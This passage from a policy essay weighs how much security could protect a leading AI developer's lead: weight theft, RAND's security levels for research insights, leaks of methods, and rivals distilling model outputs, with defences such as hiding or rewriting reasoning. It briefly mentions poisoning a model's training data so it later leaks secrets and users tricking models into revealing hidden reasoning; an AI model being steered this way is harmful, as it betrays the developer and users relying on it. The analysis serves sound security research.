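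Better security prevents only part of the expected loss. Suppose that under SL5 protection a state still had a 10 to 20 percent chance of stealing the weights over two years, or about 5 to 11 percent a year. The expected loss on a six-month lead would fall from 1.8 months a year to between 0.3 and 0.6, a reduction of 1.2 to 1.5 months. The leader would lose about as much if the same measures slowed its research by 10 percent.

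An average can also mislead a company that wants to use its lead for safety work. With a 30 percent chance of theft, a six-month lead averages 4.2 months, but the company will have either the full six months or, if its model is stolen, no lead at all. If it paused for four months based on that average, a rival might already have its model without the company knowing. A 30 percent annual risk also adds up to a 66 percent chance of at least one theft within three years.

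## Keeping research methods secret

A thief who steals a developer's methods can use them in successive models, given enough chips, data and engineers, while a stolen weights file provides only one model. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consider some insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

The Chinchilla scaling laws are a good example of an insight. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly:

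compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a model with 280 billion weights on 300 billion tokens or, for the same cost, a model a quarter of that size on four times as much text. DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text, so the smaller model should perform better. Discovering this took many training runs, but an engineer could explain it to a friend in one conversation.

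Methods are harder to guard than weights. A limit on outgoing data that would hold up a weights file for months would let a page of notes through in well under a second. Methods are also in more places, since a training recipe may exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. They give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

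### How methods get out

Methods leave a company through job moves, conversations, publications, spying and the product itself.

A researcher who joins a rival brings what they know, and may not realise that some of it is a trade secret. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees, partly because AI technology has little other legal protection. Lawsuits work best against people who copied files, and are much less effective at stopping engineers from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

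Secrets also leak through conversation. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck writes that he often gets great gossip about one AI company from friends at another. A spy can exploit this by posing as a curious colleague at a conference. Conference talks and papers can also give away methods, even when the speaker or writer thinks the important details have been left out.

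Spies may need to record only one conversation to steal a research method, so a simple recorder can be enough, though it could never capture a model's weights. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. They allege that he wanted to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial starts on 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

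Finally, a rival can buy the product and work out how it was made, though how much it can learn depends on the method. A small change to the training process may leave no visible trace, but anyone who used OpenAI's first reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem before answering.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six. Five of the six involve watching or talking to people: former employees, probing conversations, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets. The 20 experts they consulted were most worried about human spying and careless talk, which better software can't prevent.

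### What RAND recommends

The report, published by RAND in July 2026, covers three classes of insight. Training insights, such as Chinchilla, improve a model before or during its main training. Post-training insights improve it afterwards, for example by training it to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper to run or more capable, for example by having a small model draft an answer for a large one to check. Post-training and inference insights often take little computing power to apply, so a small team without the chips to train its own model could use them to improve an open-weight one.

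Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the levels SL1 to SL5 and add protections for methods to those for weights.

| Level | What it means for researchers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Ordinary computer security, mostly the same as for weights |
| SL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| SL3 | Formal compartments with codenames and separate confidentiality agreements; no personal devices for research |
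| SL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; strict rules on travel, remote work and social media |
| SL5 | Isolated, shielded buildings; vetting like a government's; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The main protection is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. Suppose a researcher who selects training data wants to know how a new training recipe responds to different mixtures of text. At SL1 she can open the recipe herself. At SL3 a colleague on the recipe team sends her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer. At SL5 she doesn't know who is on the recipe team and has to ask through an administrator. A hacker who takes over her account gets the recipe at SL1 but only the summary at SL3.

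The report recommends that developers choose a security level for each insight by weighing its value against the cost of protecting it. Most developers could reach SL2 quickly, and SL3 is similar to what defence contractors already do. SL4 and SL5 may require government help and years of preparation, so a company that might need them should start early on buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers.

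The experts disagreed about the highest levels of security. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. In *Security*, Thiergart said compartmentalisation as extreme as the US government's would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much longer such measures would keep a method secret, which a company would need to know to decide whether the measures were justified.

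### What a year's head start is worth

RAND's case for protecting methods relies on a figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. RAND gives the period as 2012 to 2023. If a follower's methods are out of date by some number of months, the extra compute it needs is:

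extra compute = 2^(months behind in methods ÷ 8)

A follower whose methods are a year old needs 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much compute as the leader. If the leader needs 100,000 chips for a training run, the follower needs about 280,000 to get the same result in the same time. A follower three months behind needs 30 percent more chips than the leader, and one two years behind needs eight times as many. The one-year figure is close to the factor of three that Aschenbrenner used to rank secrets above compute.

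A one-year head start in methods gives the leader less than a one-year overall lead, because progress also comes from adding chips. RAND cites growth in training compute of about fivefold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from methods, total growth is about 15-fold a year. A follower with the same chips as the leader but year-old methods is behind by a factor of three, which is about five months of progress for the leader (12 × log 3 ÷ log 15).

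Many followers also have far fewer chips than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. At the eight-month rate, a tenfold gap in compute is equivalent to about 27 months of progress in methods. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to improve on the leader's methods by that much to catch up, even if it had copied all of them.

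The eight-month figure is an average that may not apply to a small developer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms had raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations added less than another factor of 10, for a total below 100. Much of the remaining gain appears only in large training runs, so a stolen method is more useful to a rival with many chips, such as another leading American company, than to a small developer.

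### OpenAI's reasoning models

The best-documented case of rivals matching a valuable method is the training of reasoning models, in which the developer rewards a model for reaching the right answer after writing out its steps.

- By November 2023, OpenAI had an early version, which it called Q*, according to Buck.
- On 12 September 2024, it released o1-preview.
- In November 2024, DeepSeek offered a preview of R1 that performed about as well as o1-preview on several tests of mathematics and problem-solving, according to *Reasoning Revealed*.
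- In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 itself. In the company's own tests it beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports.

Before the release, OpenAI told senior US officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with national security officials, said the surprise was that the first company to catch up was Chinese, according to The Washington Times (2025).

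Much of what DeepSeek needed was already public. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that by mid-2024 every major AI company was publishing research on giving models more compute while they answer. OpenAI then confirmed the approach. Three weeks after launching o1, it posted *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk in which three of the people behind the model discussed how reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, had taught it to break problems into steps and correct its errors. OpenAI also says in its safety report on o1 (2024) that it used reinforcement learning on a large scale.

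Although OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, launching the model also gave competitors a hint by showing that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile: once one company has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it.

DeepSeek still had to find out how to make it work. The company had its own reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, which Epoch AI cites as an example of DeepSeek's original research. It may also have had help from OpenAI's outputs. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*).

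DeepSeek could have built R1 without stealing documents, using public research, OpenAI's announcements and its own experiments, possibly with some distillation. Theft is still possible, but several other companies also released reasoning models within months, which is easier to explain if public information was enough.

If so, shielded rooms and staff vetting would have done little to delay R1. Keeping the product private did protect the method. At least ten months passed between Q* and the release of o1-preview, but only about four between that release and R1. Some of the ten months may reflect rivals' lack of interest, since they had less reason to try an approach before anyone had shown that it worked. To keep a visible method secret for longer, a company would have to delay selling the model and lose the income.

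Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about training models to reason in this way. A developer that makes this mistake may fail to protect its most valuable methods, because RAND's approach relies on the developer to identify them.

### How long other methods lasted

Some methods that one company keeps secret are already known at others. Buck says that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. Keeping the result secret would not have given any of the three companies an advantage over the other two.

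DeepMind's lead with AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lasted somewhat longer. Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing the system within seven months of its release, despite having little public information.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new period. They put the figure for o1-preview at 8.5 months because they counted until an open-weight model matched its average score across several tests, which an updated R1 did in May 2025. In the current period, centered on agents that carry out long tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each period.

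These figures are for whole models, so they also reflect chips, data and distillation. But they suggest how quickly followers learn. If a training run takes three months, as in Epoch AI's example, Moonshot had to know enough to start training within about two months of Opus 4.5's release, or already have another way to reach the same score.

Failed experiments may stay secret for longer than successful ones, because a product shows customers what worked but not the approaches the developer abandoned. A follower may therefore spend months and a lot of compute on the same failed approaches. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up one kind of training for agents would not by itself produce massive gains.

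All of these cases share a bias, because a method that is still secret can't appear on a public list. The typical secret could last longer than four to nine months without anyone outside the companies knowing.

Even short-lived secrets can be useful if the leader keeps finding new ones. If followers match every method after five months, they are always five months behind and need about 1.5 times as much compute as the leader for the same result. If better security stretched the delay to 12 months, they would need 2.8 times as much. A secure building that takes three years to complete could be worthwhile even if no single secret lasts a year, because it would protect the secrets discovered after it was finished.

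### Whether companies still have important secrets

Buck doesn't think AI companies have many important technical secrets. He estimates that working inside one would be as useful to him as knowing now what he will know in 2.5 months, and says the company staff he asked typically gave similar answers. His main argument is that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

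His estimate is about information that would help a safety researcher, and he ranks algorithms as the least important part of it. He also already hears a lot from friends inside the companies. An engineer in Beijing who wants to build a competing model might gain more than 2.5 months from the same access. As Buck acknowledges, developers of open-weight models have probably used distillation, so their scores may overstate how good their methods are.

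*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure the effect of private methods using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares each model's score on a broad knowledge test with its training compute, then separates the gains that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies.

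Private advantages in efficiency were real but mattered less at the frontier. Microsoft, the most efficient company, got as much from its compute as small developers would from about 60 times more. But compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Efficiency on this measure doesn't predict who leads, since Microsoft ranked first and DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers.

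The study is limited as evidence about secrets because a company's advantage includes its data and any stronger models it learned from, as well as its methods. The models studied also predate most of today's agents, and the analysis leaves out the compute that reasoning models use while answering.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue instead that theft of insights could save an adversary years of work. But the threefold yearly gain they cite has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's calculation, because it includes methods that researchers published or that followers could find themselves. In the known cases, followers learned the important methods within months.

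Some evidence suggests that followers don't learn everything. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If leaks gave them complete recipes, they could skip many of those experiments.

Secrets may also become more important. Buck expects the information gap between insiders and outsiders to shrink in the short term, as competition pushes companies to release models quickly, and then to grow if AI speeds up one company's research enough to put it clearly ahead. That company would feel less pressure to sell its best model, so rivals would lose their easiest way to learn what works. It would also make more discoveries in each month of secret research.

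Dated records from inside the companies would best settle the disagreement. Whenever DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a method, OpenAI could check when its own staff first used it. If the usual gap is two or three months, Buck is right and there is little for stronger security to protect. A gap of a year or more would make the case for SL4 or SL5 much better. The records would also have to include methods that nobody outside has matched yet, and an independent auditor could collect the dates without revealing the methods.

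A survey would be easier, and Buck would like someone to do one. The best people to ask are researchers who have just moved between leading companies, since they can compare what the two companies know. Applying the analysis by Mertens and colleagues to models from 2026 would also help, if the companies disclosed how much compute they now spend on reinforcement learning.

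## Stopping rivals from training on a model's outputs

Even if a developer secures its weights and research notes perfectly, rivals can still train their own models on the answers it sells. A company that distills a model this way uses the same service as everyone else, so the developer has to pick it out from millions of ordinary customers.

### How distillation works

Suppose a follower wants its model to get better at repairing software. It uses the leader's model, the *teacher*, to train its own, the *student*:

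1. It chooses prompts, perhaps a million programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the responses, if possible with the reasoning behind each answer.
3. It filters the responses, for example by running each repaired program and discarding those that still fail.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, one token at a time.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the first step is often the hardest. The student model learns the teacher's phrasing as well as its methods, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

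The teacher model can also help without writing any of the training text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes companies using American models to remove errors from training data and to grade a student model's work. Any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a strong one to judge whether a student model has translated a large program into another language without breaking it.

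### What a student can learn

Training on a model's reasoning can improve a rival model far more than training on its answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on outputs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It scored 3 percent on grade-school math word problems after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on those models' reasoning. On harder math problems, training on the reasoning raised its score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

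Student models that are already good seem to gain less from distillation. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) covers a form of distillation in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts. One weak student improved from 44 to 48 percent on school mathematics and another from 67 to 74 percent on a harder test, but more competent students did not improve on difficult competition problems. The tests and types of model also differed, so the students' ability may not be the reason. In an experiment in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student learned slightly better from a teacher its own size than from a larger one.

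Distillation can also help with long tasks. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model consulted a stronger one during training and then worked alone. It scored 59.8 with the full method and 47.5 without the distillation step. Just imitating the responses it had produced with help raised its score to 55.4, about two-thirds of the full method's gain.

All of these students were far smaller than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. In models as large as those two, much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, where another model's transcripts cannot replace the student's own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, explains that distilled text mainly helps a model start solving a type of problem. The hard part is building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to score them. DeepSeek showed that even this initial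 help is optional when it trained one version of R1 with no distilled reasoning, although the process was less efficient.

Distillation cannot by itself put a follower ahead. The leader's answers reflect only what its model can already do, and the leader keeps working while the follower trains. A follower that collects answers in June and releases its model in September has copied the leader's June model. A distilled model can overtake the original with further training, as Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus, but the follower has to make that extra progress itself.

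### The evidence of scale

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs, and in June it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more. The numbers below come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, published in October 2026. An exchange is one prompt and its response.

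| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | February 2026 |

SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has verified the counts. They are also minimums, and they cover only Claude.

If the February figures are right, the companies collected a lot of training data. In Interconnects, Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly collected by MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His own institute used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage of training its Olmo 3 model. By the same method, Lambert's estimate for DeepSeek is only 1.5 to 4 billion tokens from Claude, which he thought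 would make a negligible difference to its next model.

OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations but gave fewer figures. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and hidden behind third-party services, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported that one campaign to extract reasoning used more than 100,000 prompts.

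The US government went further in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

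The agencies published no logs or account records that outsiders could check, and some of the details are hard to reconcile. They write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original versions of both models by January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may account for part of the mismatch. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but it is an open-weight model that can be used without a fraudulent account. The advisory is reasonable evidence that distillation took place, but it contains no measurements showing that distillation was the core of anyone's strategy.

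### The claim about Kimi K3

The White House had been making accusations since April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios said the company had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being caught. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts both statements. The September advisory repeats the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train K3, but the evidence remains unpublished.

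Fable 5 probably came out too late to have a large effect on K3. Anthropic launched it only 37 days before K3 appeared, as scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and Lambert thinks its outputs probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers in the last weeks of training. These companies can act quickly, as MiniMax did when it reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. But most of the work on K3 was probably finished before Fable 5 went on sale, and Moonshot had more time to use the outputs of older American models.

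Better chips may also have helped K3. In the interview with Froman, McGuire said the White House had accused Moonshot of training the model on banned American chips in Thailand. If this accusation and the distillation accusation are both true, K3's performance doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

### How much distillation adds

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that several other factors help Chinese companies follow so quickly at least as much as distillation does. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She agreed that there was strong evidence of distillation, but said it mainly supplies training data. A company also needs methods, chips and capable engineers, and China has such engineers. Followers can steal training data in other ways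 too. Shortly before the hearing, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies data to leading American AI companies.

Toner's ranking is a judgement, since she also said that public information doesn't show how large the effect of distillation is. CNAS says the effect is hard to measure because a clean experiment would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

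CNAS nevertheless considers the effect substantial, partly because companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to such trouble for no benefit. But the benefit could be saving money rather than time. American developers pay experts in medicine, law and mathematics to write out solutions. The Zyphra developer thinks Chinese companies could do the same, but use American models because they are much cheaper. CNAS replies that China's industry for producing such data is underdeveloped. If so, building one would take the companies some months as well as money.

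Lambert does not think distillation is crucial to the later stages of Chinese companies' training, and doubts that anyone can easily express its effect in months. He thinks it helps most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and that it matters less as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. He builds open models and uses distillation himself, so he has some interest in keeping it legal, just as Anthropic has an interest in restricting it. The small-model experiments fit his view fairly well, showing large gains for weak student models on easy problems and smaller gains elsewhere.

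### Whether the steady lag is evidence

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* infers from the timing of releases that training on American models' outputs narrows the American lead. An American company releases a model, Chinese companies collect its outputs and train on them, and a few months later they release something similar. The paper argues that the steady lag of a few months reflects this cycle, and that without it the American lead could be far larger than seven months.

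Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, but Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Its size has not followed the alleged growth of distillation. SCSP's approximate figures put the gap on Epoch's capability index at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or around the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened while the campaigns continued. Distillation may have kept it from widening more, but these figures can't show whether it did.

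A steady lag could also have other causes. If a Chinese company never used an American model but read every paper, hired people who had worked at American companies and copied each new product after its launch, it would still trail by the few months it needed to work out the method and train its own model.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is also inconclusive. Chinese models are closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles. This may be because coding and science are easier to distill, but CNAS acknowledges that Chinese companies may instead have put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

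### Finding the companies that distill

Developers can check who their customers are and look for suspicious behaviour. The agencies recommend watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. A company can avoid looking suspicious by spreading its requests across many accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is what an ordinary programmer might send.

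When Anthropic banned accounts used for distillation, the people running them replaced them within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Stricter rules would catch more of these accounts but also block more honest customers, as Toner warned.

Anthropic may not see the requests if they come through another company. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's responses with Anthropic. A rival that splits its requests among Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI lets each of them see only some of the requests. Toner recommended that the Justice Department confirm that AI companies may cooperate against distillation, because the companies' lawyers have been limiting such cooperation for fear of violating antitrust law.

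Resellers make distillation harder to detect. Chinese users who can't buy Claude directly often use *transfer stations*, grey-market services that pass prompts to an American model and send back the responses. The operator handles every conversation, so it could save them and sell them as training data. A company could then train on a million real programmers' conversations without sending Anthropic any prompts itself. Anthropic could still ban the reseller, but the prompts wouldn't reveal a distillation campaign because the programmers were doing ordinary work. SCSP notes that using a transfer station does not prove that every customer is distilling.

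Once one Chinese company has trained a model on Claude's outputs and released the weights, others can distill that model without limit, so they don't need their own access to Claude.

### Making the outputs less useful

A developer can hide a model's reasoning and show only a summary or the final answer. OpenAI, Google and others do this, although users sometimes trick the models into revealing the full reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, the model being trained still learned something from summaries, and generally learned less from answers alone.

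Hiding the reasoning was also the only defence that clearly worked in *DistillGuard* (2026), which tested nine defensive settings on three benchmarks. Removing the reasoning cut distillation to 46 percent of its usual effectiveness on mathematics. In the other 26 combinations of setting and benchmark, distillation kept at least 93 percent of its effectiveness. The simulated attacker was naive, whereas a real company would try to get around the defence.

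The agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses that suspected distillers receive. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a defence in which the teacher model writes good reasoning and then rewrites it to be less useful for training. Students that learned from the altered text did worse. Telling the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start had almost no effect, so the defence requires extra work for each response. Honest customers whom the developer wrongly suspected would also get the altered text. The protection may not last, either. The experiments in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* suggest that a follower can undo much of it through reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, which it would carry out anyway.

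### Legal penalties

American companies forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China that used a false name. LawAI, a research institute, argues that other laws fit poorly because AI developers don't own a copyright in text their models write, distillation doesn't copy a patented method, and trade-secret law is awkward to apply to answers a company sells. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies have lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

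Sanctions are a stronger option. Just Security proposes first adding offending companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, then limiting their use of American cloud services, and finally blocking their dealings with American firms. But companies on the Entity List have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet the agencies accuse it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

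The government also has to decide what to punish. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He proposes punishing the fraud used to get access instead. American companies disagree about restricting distillation. In July, Nvidia published a letter, which Meta and Microsoft also signed, urging policymakers not to restrict distillation because the whole industry uses it.

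### Delaying or withholding release

The surest way to protect a model's outputs is to avoid selling them, but developers pay for their research largely by selling access. The company in the earlier example, whose 100 million customers each receive 2,000 words a day, produces roughly 270 billion tokens daily. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples, which is between 2 and 3 percent of the example company's daily output. The company would have to stop almost all the leakage to deprive a follower of enough data, and every restriction would put off some customers.

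As a compromise, companies could sell finished products, such as a programming assistant, without direct access to the model behind them. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon give up selling direct access, because customers could go to a competitor. A company that stopped alone would also achieve little, because its competitors would still sell access to comparable models. All the leading developers would have to stop together, as they would for a pause.

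In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the security association ASIS, which also mentions claims of unauthorised access. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, only three months after Mythos did, so the restriction did not keep rivals below that level of hacking ability for long. But OpenAI was selling the comparable GPT-5.5, so this case is weak evidence of what would happen if every company withheld its best model.

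If a company releases a model three months late, rivals start collecting its outputs three months late, which delays the progress they make from those outputs by at most three months. Their own research continues in the meantime. The late release may slow that research too, because rivals can't yet learn from the product what is possible, but it also leaves the public knowing less about what the company has built.

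### The months at stake

The highest estimate of how much distillation shortens the lead is Chhabra's, which works out at six to nine months. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months also depends on tighter chip controls, so stopping distillation would account for only part of the increase. A newer forecast, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months and likewise attributes it to both chip shortages and the crackdown on distillation.

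Chhabra's estimate implies that distillation has been very important. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, about 20 months before he spoke. If Chinese companies roughly kept pace with the leaders over that period, the share of their progress that came from distillation would be:

share from distillation = months of lead lost ÷ months elapsed

Six to nine months is 30 to 45 percent of 20 months. That seems high, since much of a model's improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, and the largest campaign Anthropic has reported began only in April 2026. A share of 10 to 20 percent, or a loss of two to four months, is more plausible, but no published experiment settles the question.

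The effect might also fade. A writer at the newsletter Interconnected expects that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most, because large ones such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. If Chinese companies took a year to build their own supply of expert-written data, stopping distillation would slow them mainly during that year and add little to the lead afterwards.

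## How many months protection could add

A Chinese developer that never obtained an American file, recipe or answer would still make progress every month, so stopping leaks can only partly slow it down. Security can reduce what tilmanr and Schaeffer call the derived part of a follower's progress, but not the homegrown part, which comes from the follower's own compute, talent and data.

A developer's own security affects only some of the derived sources. OpenAI can guard its files and ban suspicious accounts, but stopping chip smuggling takes customs officers and prosecutors. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on banned chips, and better security at Anthropic would not have prevented that. The companies that sell training environments (practice tasks that software can score) choose their own customers.

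*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Nobody has measured this yet, and the essay's own evidence is mostly posts on X.

Experts disagree widely about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls it essential to their rise, based on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Such papers show that researchers use the technique, but not how good the models would be without it. According to *On Kimi K3*, distillation from Claude clearly contributed to that model's performance but comes nowhere close to fully explaining it. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index is exactly on the Chinese trend line, and its large size (2.8 trillion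 weights) could explain much of its performance. But distillation may also have helped the earlier models that make up the trend line, so K3's place on it doesn't show how much distillation helped K3.

### What security cannot stop

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He said a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese companies to make efficiency central to their research. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to each other, that needs less compute, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built another version that can handle a million tokens with much less compute and memory. Moonshot also designed Kimi K2 Thinking to store its weights as four-bit numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run.

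Chan also pointed to China's supply of researchers. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. That share overstates the talent available to Chinese companies, because many of them work abroad. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

China has less compute than the United States. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. But China's domestic chip supply is growing. Chan reports that domestic chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90 percent before 2023. He thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the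 near term but may speed up the country's chip industry in the long run.

Protection also can't keep rivals from using published research. OpenAI can stop publishing its own methods, but universities and other companies will continue to publish theirs. Chinese developers release detailed technical reports, so Z.ai can learn from DeepSeek without any American help. American companies read those reports too, so a leader that keeps its own methods secret can still copy from followers, which helps it stay ahead.

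Followers also make some of the leader's discoveries independently. Teams with similar chips, the same public papers and the same problem will often try the same things, as when Anthropic and OpenAI each learned the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. A secret is useful only until a follower obtains it or discovers it independently. Suppose a leak would give Moonshot a method after three months, and its own researchers would find it after five. Perfect secrecy would then delay Moonshot by two months, but it would add no delay if the researchers would have found the method after two months.

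Finally, once a product is on sale, everyone can see that its approach works. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek's own methods may explain the difference, or building a reasoning model may have been easier after OpenAI had shown it was possible.

### An illustrative model

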